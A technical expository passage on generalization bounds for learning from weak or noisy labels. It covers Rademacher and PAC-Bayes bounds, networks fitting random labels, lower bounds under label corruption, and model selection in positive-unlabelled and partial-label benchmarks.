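A norm of 10 is not an extreme choice. The network that Lu and colleagues trained on MNIST has four hidden layers of 300 units. With Glorot initialisation, a common way to draw the starting weights, the product of its layer norms is already about 150,000 before training begins. MNIST images have a length of about 9 when their pixels run from 0 to 1. (The network also used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers and which the theorem doesn't cover.)

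Most of the excess comes from contraction. The loss stays between 0 and 1 however large the scores are, so the complexity of the losses is at most $1/2$. The contraction bound doesn't use this limit and instead grows with the full range of the scores, which can reach a million in this class.

The amplification factor makes up only a factor of 5 of the network's 840,000. With correct labels the term is still 168,000, yet networks of this kind learn MNIST well from correct labels. The linear model's term of 2.3 is also vacuous, although that model barely overfitted in the matching experiment. In the table, the network has a larger term than the linear model, which matches the measured overfitting, but the bound is also far worse for a well-labelled network than for a badly labelled linear model.

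Using other norms can make the bounds smaller. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and for a large random matrix it is much smaller than the Frobenius norm. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) proves a bound, independent of network size, that uses the Frobenius norm only for the first layer and spectral norms for the rest. But for the simpler class that the proof builds on, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the square of the norm limit divided by the desired accuracy.

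### Networks that fit random labels

A tighter norm would not help if the class can fit arbitrary labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by replacing every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and training standard networks with the same settings they had used for the true labels. The table gives accuracies in per cent for training without weight decay or random image cropping. All four networks fitted the true training labels perfectly.

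| Network | Parameters | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.8 | 100.0 | 9.8 |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.1 | 99.8 | 9.9 |
| Three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.4 | 100.0 | 10.5 |
| One hidden layer | 1.21 million | 50.5 | 99.3 | 10.6 |

A larger Inception network, without new tuning, fitted 95.2 per cent of more than a million random labels from 1,000 classes on ImageNet. Networks also fitted images of pure noise.

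Because this test is close to the definition of Rademacher complexity, Zhang and colleagues expect the complexity of these networks to be near 1 for two-class versions of the task. The bound would be equally vacuous for all four networks, although their test accuracies with true labels differ by up to 35 points. It would also be the same for true and random labels, because it depends on the hypothesis class and the images but not on how the labels relate to the images.

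Even a shallow network can fit any labels. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with $2n+p$ parameters can produce any outputs on any $n$ distinct inputs of dimension $p$. The construction projects the inputs to different points on a line and places the threshold of one hidden unit just before each point. The first input along the line activates one unit, the second activates two, and so on, so one can set the output weights one after another to produce any values. For 60,000 MNIST images this takes 120,784 parameters.

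The Inception network and the fully connected networks still fitted random labels when trained with weight decay, though AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on them. With true labels, weight decay changed the small Inception's test accuracy by less than half a percentage point. These results make the failure of weight decay in the two-pool experiments less surprising.

When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. A class with a complexity near 1 contains the memorising classifier that a corrected loss rewards, but complexity alone does not show whether that classifier has a lower estimated risk than the perfect one. With correct labels, the perfect classifier also fits the training set, so minimising the training loss doesn't rule it out, whereas with flipped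 labels the memorising classifier has a far lower estimated risk.

### Only the classifiers that training reaches

A bound might be far smaller if it covered only the classifiers that gradient descent produces, since training never visits most of the class. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) argue in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that even this restriction can fail to give a small bound. *Uniform convergence* means bounding the uniform deviation of a class, as Rademacher bounds do.

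A popular refinement of norm-based bounds measures how far the weights have moved from their starting values instead of how large they are. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) does this for networks with one hidden layer, and its bound avoids a factor in older bounds that grows with the network's width. Nagarajan and Kolter trained five-layer networks on MNIST, one image at a time, until 99 per cent of the training images had a margin of at least 10. The distance from the starting weights grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$, where $n$ is the number of training images. The test error fell like $n^{-0.43}$, while two published bounds grew like $n^{0.68}$. At these rates, ten times as much data would divide the error by 2.7 and multiply the bounds by 4.8.

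Nagarajan and Kolter did not plot the bound of Golowich and colleagues, but they expect it to behave no better because it contains nearly the same norms. Lu and colleagues claim that their bound for deep networks shrinks at the same rate as for linear models. That rate is $1/\sqrt n$ if the norm limits stay fixed, but a larger training set may need larger limits for the class to contain the trained network. The bounds that Nagarajan and Kolter did plot behaved better when training used larger batches. Noisy labels could make the norms grow more, as they did in earlier work on kernel methods that Nagarajan and Kolter cite.

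Their main theorem uses a linear classifier and correct labels. Each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal is $2yu$, with $\|u\|^2=1/n$, and the noise $z$ has $N$ independent Gaussian coordinates of variance $32/N$. Starting from zero weights, one gradient step per example gives weights of $2nu$ on the signal and $\sum_iy_iz_i$ on the noise. Suppose there are a thousand noise coordinates per training example.

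- On a new input, the signal adds 4 to the margin and the noise adds a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1. Nearly every answer is right.
- On a training input, the weights contain that input's own noise, which adds about 32. The margin is about 36.
- If we reverse the noise part of a training input and keep its label, the margin is about $4-32=-28$. The classifier gets every such input wrong.

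Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed sample is as likely as the original. A uniform bound may exclude a fraction $\delta$ of samples, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier. If $\delta$ is at most a quarter, then for at least half of all samples the bound must hold on both the sample and its reversal. This includes the case of a classifier trained on one such sample and evaluated on its reversal, where its error is 1 although its true risk is almost 0. The uniform deviation is therefore close to 1, even if the class contains only the nearly perfect classifiers that training produces.

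The usual Rademacher calculation gives a similar answer. The weights have length about $6\sqrt n$, the inputs have length about 5.7 and the training margin is 36, so the complexity divided by the margin is $6\sqrt n\times5.7/(36\sqrt n)\approx0.94$ for every sample size.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained network with 100,000 hidden units. The network had to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.1, in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error fell like $1/\sqrt n$. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified every moved point. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that networks learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have many tiny distortions around the training points.

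### Replies

The theorem depends on deviations in both directions. In the example, the error on the reversed sample is far above the true risk, but a guarantee for the trained classifier only needs to limit how far its estimate can fall below the true risk. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* stresses that no such impossibility result can hold for one-sided deviations. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this limitation, but add that existing techniques in effect bound both sides and are hard to make one-sided. For Rademacher complexity, the one-sided and two-sided bounds differ only by a small constant.

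This distinction matters for weak supervision, where the harm comes from risk estimates that are too low rather than too high. A network that memorises flipped labels has an estimate far below its true risk, so even a one-sided bound would have to be large. Nagarajan and Kolter's example therefore does not describe how weakly supervised networks fail. Every classifier in their class is good, yet the two-sided bound is large, so a large two-sided bound is not evidence of overfitting.

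Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, keep the technique but apply it to a stand-in for the trained classifier. If $h$ is the trained classifier and $g$ the stand-in, then

$$R(h)=\hat R(g)+\big[R(g)-\hat R(g)\big]+\big[R(h)-R(g)\big].$$

Uniform convergence has to control only the first bracket, and $g$ can come from a much smaller class. In the linear example, $g$ could be the classifier with its noise weights deleted. Bounding the second bracket still requires a separate argument that the deleted part does little harm on new inputs, and that takes some knowledge of the data distribution. Nagarajan and Kolter had considered the same simplified classifier and objected that a bound for it would not fully explain why the original one works. Negrea and colleagues also treat a classifier that fits noisy labels, using a substitute classifier with the noise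 removed. *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (2021) re-examines the two-spheres example using an exact formula for a trained network, and attributes the failure of uniform convergence to a degeneracy of the model on that dataset.

### Bounds that charge for one network

A different approach avoids paying for the whole class. Before seeing the data, the learner gives every possible classifier $h$ a probability $P(h)$, called a prior. Hoeffding's inequality, with a share $P(h)$ of the allowed failure probability for each classifier, gives

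$$R(h)\le\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h))+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

for all of them at once. A classifier that a fixed code can describe in $b$ bits can have a prior of $2^{-b}$, so its charge is $b\ln2$. *PAC-Bayes* bounds generalise this to a random choice among networks. They replace $\ln(1/P(h))$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of chosen networks has moved from the prior.

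The MNIST network of Lu and colleagues has about 505,500 weights. At 32 bits per weight and with 60,000 correct labels, the square root is about 9.7, which is vacuous but far smaller than 168,000. If the network could be reduced to 10,000 bits without losing its fit, the square root would be 0.24. Training on two pools with shares of 0.6 and 0.4 multiplies this by 5, as it does a Rademacher bound, giving 1.2. Because the number of bits is under the square root, it would have to fall by a factor of 25, to about 400, to bring the value back to 0.24.

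*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) traces the progress of such bounds. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy obtained an error bound below 1 for a neural network by choosing the distribution over weights that minimised a PAC-Bayes bound. Later work compressed networks for ImageNet, and a 2022 bound limited the error of one of them to at most 40.9 per cent. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would give an error of 99.9 per cent. Most of these guarantees cover a randomised or compressed network instead of the one that training produced.

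Bounds for language models use the same approach. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) reports non-vacuous bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters. It counts each token (a word or part of a word) as a data point, which makes the sample far larger. Earlier bounds counted whole documents and needed such heavy compression that the compressed models wrote poor text.

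More recent papers shrink the set of choices instead. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) bounds the search over prompts and keeps the weights fixed. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes only the change from the pretrained model to the trained one. Such a bound applies to the reward the grader gives, so if the grader is noisy, converting the bound to true accuracy would reintroduce the factor $1/J$. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies compression bounds to models that grade answers.

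The prior can also depend on the data, as long as the proof accounts for this. *From Privacy to Generalization* (2026) learns a prior with differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single example, and gets non-vacuous bounds for standard networks on MNIST. According to *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026), the PAC-Bayes complexity term becomes meaningful at practical scale once the prior follows the path of training. This fits the evidence from positive-unlabelled learning that the training path matters as much as the estimator.

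*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) notes that even the best of these bounds remain significantly weaker than an estimate from held-out data. With shares of 0.6 and 0.4, two held-out pools of 5,000 records each would estimate a perfect classifier's risk with a standard deviation of about 0.024, whatever the size of the network. But the held-out estimate only gives the risk of one classifier and doesn't explain why training found it.

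### Can any bound be tight?

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that any bound that depends only on the training sample, the trained classifier and its class must be loose in some cases. The result applies to a class that can produce every possible labelling of $m$ inputs and a learner that sees at most $m/2$ examples.

Suppose a classifier fits all the training labels. It might come from a learner that always returns this classifier, on a task where it happens to be perfect, so its risk is 0. Or it might come from a learner that fitted the seen inputs and guessed the labels of the rest. At least half of the inputs are unseen, and about half of the guesses are wrong, so the risk is about $1/4$ or more. The sample and the classifier are the same in both cases, so any formula for the risk that uses only these must be off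 by at least about $1/8$ in one of them.

A formula could also take the training algorithm into account. But Gastpar and colleagues show that, for certain rich classes, no error estimate is accurate on every task if the algorithm learns some tasks well. One example is the class of parity functions, which indicate whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones. If an algorithm favours some of these functions, no estimate is reliably within $1/4$ of the true error on all of them.

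The theorems do not rule out a tight bound for a particular algorithm on a particular kind of data, and they do not cover bounds that use held-out data. Gastpar and colleagues conclude that researchers should openly state their assumptions about the algorithm and the data. They acknowledge that others doubt whether a bound needs to be tight in every case.

Many newer explanations rely on the idea that training prefers simple networks among those that fit the data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that classical theorems concern the simplicity of a *class* that the learner fixes in advance. They find no theorem that connects the simplicity of a single network, such as a small norm, to good performance on new data. Compression bounds are consistent with this, because they hold for any prior, including one that gives complicated networks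 the shortest codes. Their guarantee comes from fixing the code before seeing the data, and whether short codes go with low error depends on the task.

### Predictions for weak supervision

Rademacher bounds make useful predictions when the class is fixed and has modest capacity. For linear models, Niu and colleagues' condition predicted the sample size at which positive-unlabelled learning overtook supervised learning. The amplification factor roughly tracked how the linear model got worse as the two pools became more alike. Both predictions compare bounds for the same class, so a constant that is far too large cancels out.

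This cancellation doesn't help in choosing a correction for a deep network. Clipping and the absolute value both have slope 1, so the bound of Lu and colleagues is the same for both. Yet with the most similar pools on MNIST, the network was almost 10 points more accurate with clipping than with the absolute value. The uncorrected estimator has a smaller bound than either correction, but it was far less accurate than both.

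The bounds also do not indicate when to stop training. With fixed norm limits, they do not depend on the number of epochs, so the uncorrected network has the same bound at its best epoch as at the end of training, after its accuracy has collapsed.

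## How the settings compare when labels are few

The amplification factors and sample sizes in the bounds indicate which data a learner with few labels should collect.

| Setting | Corrected loss | Amplification factor | Sample size that limits the bound | Hardest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels or preferences flipped at rate $\rho$ | $\frac{(1-\rho)\,\ell(y)-\rho\,\ell(-y)}{1-2\rho}$ | $\frac{1}{1-2\rho}$ | Noisy labels | $\rho=1/2$: the labels carry no information |
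| Positive-unlabelled, class prior $\pi$ | $\pi[\ell(+1)-\ell(-1)]$ on positives, $\ell(-1)$ on the pool | $1+2\pi$ | Confirmed positives | $\pi$ near 1: the pool holds hardly any negatives, but the factor stays below 3 |
| Two unlabelled pools, shares $\theta>\theta'$ | $a\,\ell(+1)-b\,\ell(-1)$ on pool 1, $d\,\ell(-1)-c\,\ell(+1)$ on pool 2 | $\frac{1}{\theta-\theta'}$ for balanced test classes | The smaller pool | Equal shares: the pools are indistinguishable |
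| Complementary labels, $K$ classes | $\sum_j\ell(j)-(K-1)\,\ell(\bar y)$ | $K-1$ | Labels that name each class, about $n/K$ | Many classes: each label rules out very little |
| Matching the proportions in two pools | None: the objective compares predicted and known shares | $\frac{1}{2(\theta-\theta')}$ on conversion to true risk | The smaller pool | Equal shares: reversing every answer costs nothing |
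| Rewards from an imperfect grader | $\frac{r-\rho_{\rm acc}}{J}$ | $\frac1J$ | Questions, since the model can always write more answers | $J=0$: nothing to learn, and below 0 wrong answers take over |

For positive-unlabelled data and for two pools, the factor is the sum of the absolute weights on the sample averages. This sum is 1 for correctly labelled data. As with flipped labels, the number of examples needed grows with the square of the factor. Matching 100 correct labels takes about 2,500 records split evenly between pools with shares of 0.6 and 0.4, or about 200 marks from a grader that rejects 20 per cent of correct answers and accepts 10 per cent of wrong ones.

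The factor doesn't cover losses that are unbounded above. *Learning with Multiple Complementary Labels* notes that such losses can make the estimated risk unbounded below. This can happen even with three classes, where the factor is 2.

Newer settings follow the same pattern. *A Unified Empirical Risk Minimization Framework for Flexible N-Tuples Weak Supervision* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies groups of examples that meet a condition, such as all belonging to the same unknown class. The method treats the grouped examples and an ordinary unlabelled pool as two mixtures of positives and negatives, inverts the mixing matrix and corrects the negative terms. If 60 per cent of the population is positive, 69 per cent of the examples in same-class pairs are positive, and the factor is about 10. For groups of three, the share is 77 per cent and the factor is about 5. If the population is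 exactly half positive, the groups are too, so the matrix has no inverse.

### The size of the corrected loss

van Rooyen and Williamson give a general version of this comparison. Suppose that ERM chooses among $N$ classifiers fixed in advance, using labels whose corruption has a left inverse. Their bound implies that its average estimation error is at most

$$\|\tilde\ell\|_\infty\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n}},$$

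where $\|\tilde\ell\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value of the corrected loss. The same formula holds for correct labels with the original loss in place of the corrected one. Corruption therefore changes the constant but not the $1/\sqrt n$ rate, which is why they measure its difficulty by the ratio of the two sizes. With zero–one loss, a hundred classifiers and 10,000 labels, the bound is 0.030 for correct labels and 0.091 when 40 per cent are flipped.

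With other losses, this ratio can rise from 3 to as much as the largest absolute row sum of the matrix used to rewrite the loss. For symmetric flips, that sum is $1/(1-2\rho)$, which is 5 here and equals the amplification factor.

### A lower bound from two populations

Van Rooyen and Williamson use Le Cam's method to prove that corruption makes learning harder. The method gives lower bounds that hold for every learning algorithm. An upper bound isn't enough to prove this because it can be loose.

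In the simplest possible problem, a clinic records only its patients' diagnoses, so a classifier must call everyone ill or everyone healthy. The proportion of patients who are ill is unknown, but it is either 55 or 45 per cent. The better answer is wrong 45 per cent of the time and the worse one 55 per cent, so the best answer for one population has an estimation error of 0.10 in the other. This error is called the separation, $s$.

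A learner that did well in both populations would in effect be identifying the population from its sample. How well anyone can do that depends on the total variation distance $V$, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two populations give to any event. For one diagnosis, $V=0.55-0.45=0.10$. If both populations are equally likely, even the best guess is wrong with probability $\frac12(1-V)$. A sample of $n$ diagnoses increases $V$ at most $n$-fold. In the worse of the two populations, the average estimation error of any learner is therefore at least

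$$\frac s4\,(1-nV).$$

With five correct diagnoses this is 0.0125.

Corruption makes the two populations look more alike. If 40 per cent of diagnoses flip, the recorded share of ill patients is 51 per cent in one population and 49 per cent in the other, so $V$ falls from 0.10 to 0.02. In general, corruption by a matrix $T$ reduces $V$ to at most $\alpha(T)V$, where

$$\alpha(T)=\frac12\max_{i,j}\sum_k|T_{ki}-T_{kj}| .$$

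The coefficient $\alpha$ is the largest total variation distance between the observed-label distributions of any two true classes. It is 1 if some two classes never produce the same label, and 0 if all classes have the same label distribution. For symmetric flips, the two columns of $T$ are $(1-\rho,\rho)$ and $(\rho,1-\rho)$, so $\alpha=1-2\rho$.

The lower bound becomes $\frac s4(1-\alpha nV)$, so $n$ corrupted labels count as $\alpha n$ correct ones. Twenty-five noisy diagnoses with a flip rate of 0.4 give the same bound as five correct ones. Van Rooyen and Williamson prove that $\alpha$ also limits a broad family of other distances, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so sharper versions of the argument are possible. If the method gives a lower bound of $C/\sqrt n$ for correct labels, it gives $C/\sqrt{\alpha n}$ for corrupted ones.

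### The gap between the bounds

The table shows how many times more labels each bound needs under symmetric flips to match its value for correct labels. The upper bound here uses the amplification factor.

| Flip rate | $\alpha$ | Lower bound, $1/\alpha$ | Upper bound, $1/\alpha^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |

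van Rooyen and Williamson say they don't know whether the upper or the lower bound is to blame. They add that the gap disappears for specific losses and corruptions, but their own figures for symmetric flips don't support this. At a flip rate of 0.45, the corrected zero–one loss has a size of 5.5, which still implies 30 times as many labels, against 10 in the lower bound.

In the clinic example with symmetric flips, the best way to tell the two populations apart is to take the majority of the recorded diagnoses. Being right 95 per cent of the time takes about 270 correct diagnoses or about 6,800 noisy ones, which is 25 times as many. So on this problem no method can avoid the full increase in labels given by the upper bound. Flipping divides the difference between the populations by five but hardly changes the random variation, so averaging away that variation takes 25 times as many labels.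 The coefficient $\alpha$ does not give this factor of 25 because it has to cover every distance and every pair of populations. The Kullback–Leibler divergence here does shrink by a factor of 25, from 0.0201 to 0.0008.

This also answers the question that van Rooyen and Williamson's purchasing rule left open. The clinic should pay only a twenty-fifth as much for a label with a 40 per cent flip rate as for a correct one. The rule would value the noisy label at a fifth, because their lower bound suggests buying the data with the highest $\alpha$ per unit of cost.

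Learning with missing labels needs fewer examples than the upper bound implies. If a random tenth of examples have labels, $\alpha=0.1$ and the worst-case size of the corrected loss is 10. The lower bound is then 10 times as many examples as with full labelling, and the upper bound is 100 times as many. Discarding the unlabelled examples and training on the rest needs only 10 times as many.

The number of complementary labels needed can match either bound. With ten classes $\alpha=1/9$, so the lower bound implies nine times as many labels as ordinary supervision and the upper bound implies 81 times as many. If a picture shows either a cat or a dog and the learner has to decide which is more likely, one complementary label in nine names one of these two animals and is as informative as an ordinary label. Nine times as many labels are then enough, and the unbiased estimator achieves this because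 its loss rarely reaches the extreme values on which the upper bound depends. If instead all ten classes are plausible, and cats have a probability of 0.11 against 0.09 for dogs, the labels "not a cat" and "not a dog" have probabilities of 0.099 and 0.101. The difference is nine times smaller than with ordinary labels and the random variation is about the same, so the learner needs 81 times as many labels.

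### Where fewer labels could be enough

These lower bounds concern the hardest pair of populations that the learner can't rule out. Easier problems need fewer labels, even with the same corruption. Van Rooyen and Williamson show that if the true classes don't overlap and a finite list of candidates includes the perfect classifier, the error of ERM on flipped labels falls as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$.

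A bad classifier can match or beat the perfect one only if at least half of the labels flip on the examples where the two disagree. At a flip rate of 0.4, this becomes very unlikely once they disagree on several hundred examples. At this flip rate, with 1,000 candidates and 10,000 labels, the selected classifier has an error of at most about 5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Ten times as many labels would reduce this bound to 0.5 per cent. If the original 10,000 labels were all correct, the same argument would give a bound of 0.1 per cent, about 50 times smaller than with flipped labels.

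A better correction formula therefore can't, in general, remove the need for extra labels when flips are symmetric. Knowledge that narrows the choice of classifiers can reduce the number of labels needed, because it rules out some of the hard pairs. Features learned without labels provide such knowledge, and they gave the largest improvement in Feng and colleagues' experiments with heavily flipped labels.

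### Which examples to collect

In positive-unlabelled learning, the confirmed positives usually limit accuracy. The bound of Niu and colleagues is a constant times

$$\frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{n_+}}+\frac1{\sqrt{n_u}} .$$

With a class prior of 0.5, 100 positives and 59,900 unlabelled examples, the term for the positives is 0.100 and the term for the unlabelled examples is 0.004. An unlimited pool of unlabelled examples would lower the sum by only 4 per cent, while four times as many positives would lower it by almost half, from 0.104 to 0.054.

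For the linear functions considered earlier, the bound at these sample sizes was 0.52. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 3,900 positives with the same unlabelled pool, or about 2,500 with an unlimited one, so more unlabelled data becomes useful once positives are no longer so scarce.

If both kinds of example cost money, the bound gives a rule for splitting a fixed budget. Let $c_+$ be the price of a positive and $c_u$ the price of an unlabelled example. The sum is smallest when

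$$\frac{n_u}{n_+}=\left(\frac{c_+}{2\pi c_u}\right)^{2/3}.$$

At $\pi=0.5$, if a positive example costs 100 times as much as an unlabelled one, it is best to buy about 22 unlabelled examples for each positive. The ratio of 599 to one above would be right only if a positive cost about 14,700 times as much as an unlabelled example. In practice, unlabelled examples are often free.

If positives are rare, say $\pi=0.01$, and the samples are the same, the terms are 0.002 and 0.004, so the unlabelled pool now accounts for two thirds of the sum. The bound is only 0.03, but a rule that labels everyone negative has a risk of 0.01, so the bound is little evidence that the classifier can find any positives.

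With two unlabelled pools, the error bound depends mainly on the size of the smaller one. If positives make up 0.6 of one pool and 0.4 of the other, and the test classes are balanced, a pool of $n$ records contributes $2.5/\sqrt n$ to the bound. Pools of 500 and 50,000 records contribute 0.112 and 0.011, so enlarging the second pool would barely tighten the bound.

Higher-capacity classes also need more labels. If the complexity of a class is $C/\sqrt n$, doubling $C$ doubles the capacity terms, and bringing them back down takes four times as much data. A clinic with 100 confirmed cases would need 400, and a pool four times as large. Halving $C$ would let it keep the same capacity terms with 25 cases and a quarter of the pool, although the approximation error might rise. For a class that can memorise any sample, more data doesn't reduce the capacity terms.

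### Choosing a model without correct labels

A learner without correct labels must still choose the learning rate, the correction and the stopping point, and can do so by comparing candidates with the unbiased estimator on held-out weak data. Ishida and colleagues point out that this works whatever method trained the model, so the unbiased estimator can validate even a model trained with a biased correction.

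Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the error for one fixed classifier, extends to several candidates. If the corrected zero–one loss has range $B$ and there are $m$ held-out examples, then for $M$ fixed candidates all the estimates are within

$$B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2m}}$$

of the true risks with probability at least $1-\delta$. Take 1,000 held-out labels and 95 per cent confidence. With correct labels the margin is 0.04 for one candidate and 0.08 for 2,000. With 40 per cent of labels flipped, the margins are 0.21 and 0.38. Comparing more candidates makes the estimates less reliable, but only slowly, and the amplification factor of 5 does much more damage.

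The selected classifier's estimated accuracy will also be too high. Suppose a learner holds out 100 positives and 1,000 unlabelled examples, with $\pi=0.5$, and compares classifiers that are all 85 per cent accurate in each class. Each accuracy estimate has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. If the estimates were independent, the highest-scoring of ten classifiers would look about 6 points more accurate than it is, and the highest-scoring of 2,000 about 13 points. Checkpoints from the same run make many of the same mistakes, so the real inflation is smaller. If the candidates are equally good, this inflation doesn't make the choice worse, but the learner needs a separate sample to measure the chosen classifier's accuracy.

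### Results from two benchmarks

Wang and colleagues' positive-unlabelled benchmark tested selection on this scale. For each method and data split, they trained ten randomly chosen configurations for 20,000 steps and saved results every 100 steps, giving 2,000 candidates. They then compared three ways of picking a candidate on held-out data: the unbiased zero–one estimate, a ranking measure and the true labels.

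The ranking measure is the share of positive–unlabelled pairs in which the positive example gets the higher score. Computing it doesn't require the class prior $\pi$. On average, it equals $(1-\pi)$ times the share of positive–negative pairs ranked correctly, plus $\pi/2$. With $\pi=0.5$, a perfect ranking scores 0.75, and differences between models are half as large as they would be on positive–negative pairs.

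The table shows test accuracy in per cent on the first CIFAR-10 task. VPU fits a model of the class probabilities directly, and Holistic-PU uses how predictions change over training.

| Method | Chosen by unbiased estimate | Chosen by ranking | Chosen by true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, positives returned to pool | 85.9 | 84.2 | 86.5 |
| Non-negative, positives returned | 85.5 | 86.0 | 86.4 |
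| Non-negative, positives removed | 82.0 | 75.6 | 82.4 |
| VPU, positives removed | 84.9 | 65.7 | 85.8 |
| Holistic-PU | 50.2 | 50.0 | 81.8 |

On this task, selection by the unbiased estimate instead of true labels usually reduced performance only slightly. There were 23 versions, counting methods with and without returned positives separately. For all but Holistic-PU, the drop was between 0.3 and 2.6 points, and the median was 1.2. The median was 1.8 on the second CIFAR-10 task, and 2.5 and 2.7 on the two ImageNette tasks. The benchmark uses 20,000 CIFAR-10 images but only 6,000 from ImageNette, so noisier validation may explain part of the difference.

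Holistic-PU's failure is harder to explain. The selected model classified almost every example as positive. The unbiased estimate of such a model's accuracy averages only 50 per cent, and sampling noise is unlikely to hide a difference of more than 30 points.

Selecting models by ranking can also fail because ranking ignores the model's cutoff between positive and negative. A model can order the examples well and still call nearly all of them positive. Selecting by ranking worked well when ranking was the goal. For the non-negative method with returned positives, the selected models ranked 93.1 per cent of pairs correctly, against 92.2 when selected by the unbiased estimate and 93.0 when selected with true labels. Wang and colleagues recommend matching the selection measure to the goal.

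*Realistic Evaluation of Deep Partial-Label Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies model selection for partial labels, where each example has a set of candidate classes. Its simplest measure is the *covering rate*, the share of held-out examples for which the predicted class is in the candidate set. If each wrong class is in the set with probability one half, classifiers with accuracies of 80 and 70 per cent have covering rates of 90 and 85 per cent. The covering rate ranks the two classifiers correctly but halves the difference between them. With a single complementary label among ten classes, which leaves nine candidates, the covering rates would be 97.8 and 96.7 per cent.

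A second measure, *approximated accuracy*, also depends on how confident the model is. If the predicted class is in the candidate set, the score is the model's probability for that class divided by its total probability for the set. This is an unbiased estimate of accuracy when the model's probabilities are correct and the candidate sets meet certain conditions. But an overconfident model scores higher than a less confident one that makes the same predictions.

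They tested both measures on CIFAR-10 images labelled by ten annotators, who could each pick several classes. The results below are a ResNet's test accuracies, in per cent, on the harder version of the data, which keeps only the largest candidate set for each image and often leaves out the true class. PRODEN gradually shifts its training weight towards the candidate the network gives the highest probability.

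| Method | Covering rate | Approximated accuracy | True labels, last checkpoint | True labels, any checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRODEN | 75.0 | 68.5 | 74.8 | 76.9 |
| Forward correction | 70.0 | 43.1 | 70.5 | 71.0 |
| Surrogate loss $-\ln(1-p_{\bar y})$ | 69.7 | 60.5 | 69.6 | 71.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 33.9 | 33.6 | 31.4 | 34.0 |

Selecting by covering rate lost at most 2 points for these methods, even compared with selecting by true labels with a free choice of checkpoint. Selecting by approximated accuracy lost up to 28 points. The covering rate is guaranteed to rank classifiers correctly on average if wrong classes are added to the sets uniformly at random. In their 2026 review, Wang and colleagues warn that this guarantee may not hold under other labelling processes. Human annotators don't choose uniformly, so the guarantee doesn't cover the covering rate's success here.

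*CLImage* describes an alternative to the unbiased estimate for complementary labels, the surrogate complementary estimation loss, which Wang and colleagues credit to Lin and Lin. It turns the model's class probabilities into predictions of the complementary labels and measures their log loss. This avoids the noise that comes from multiplying losses by $K-1$, but it doesn't estimate accuracy.

When only a few correct labels are available, training on them may work better than saving them for validation. Wang and colleagues compared the two uses in a pilot experiment on their annotated images. One version of each method used the labels to tune its hyperparameters, and the other kept the defaults and added the labelled images to its training data. For many methods that needed little tuning, training on the labels gave higher accuracy.
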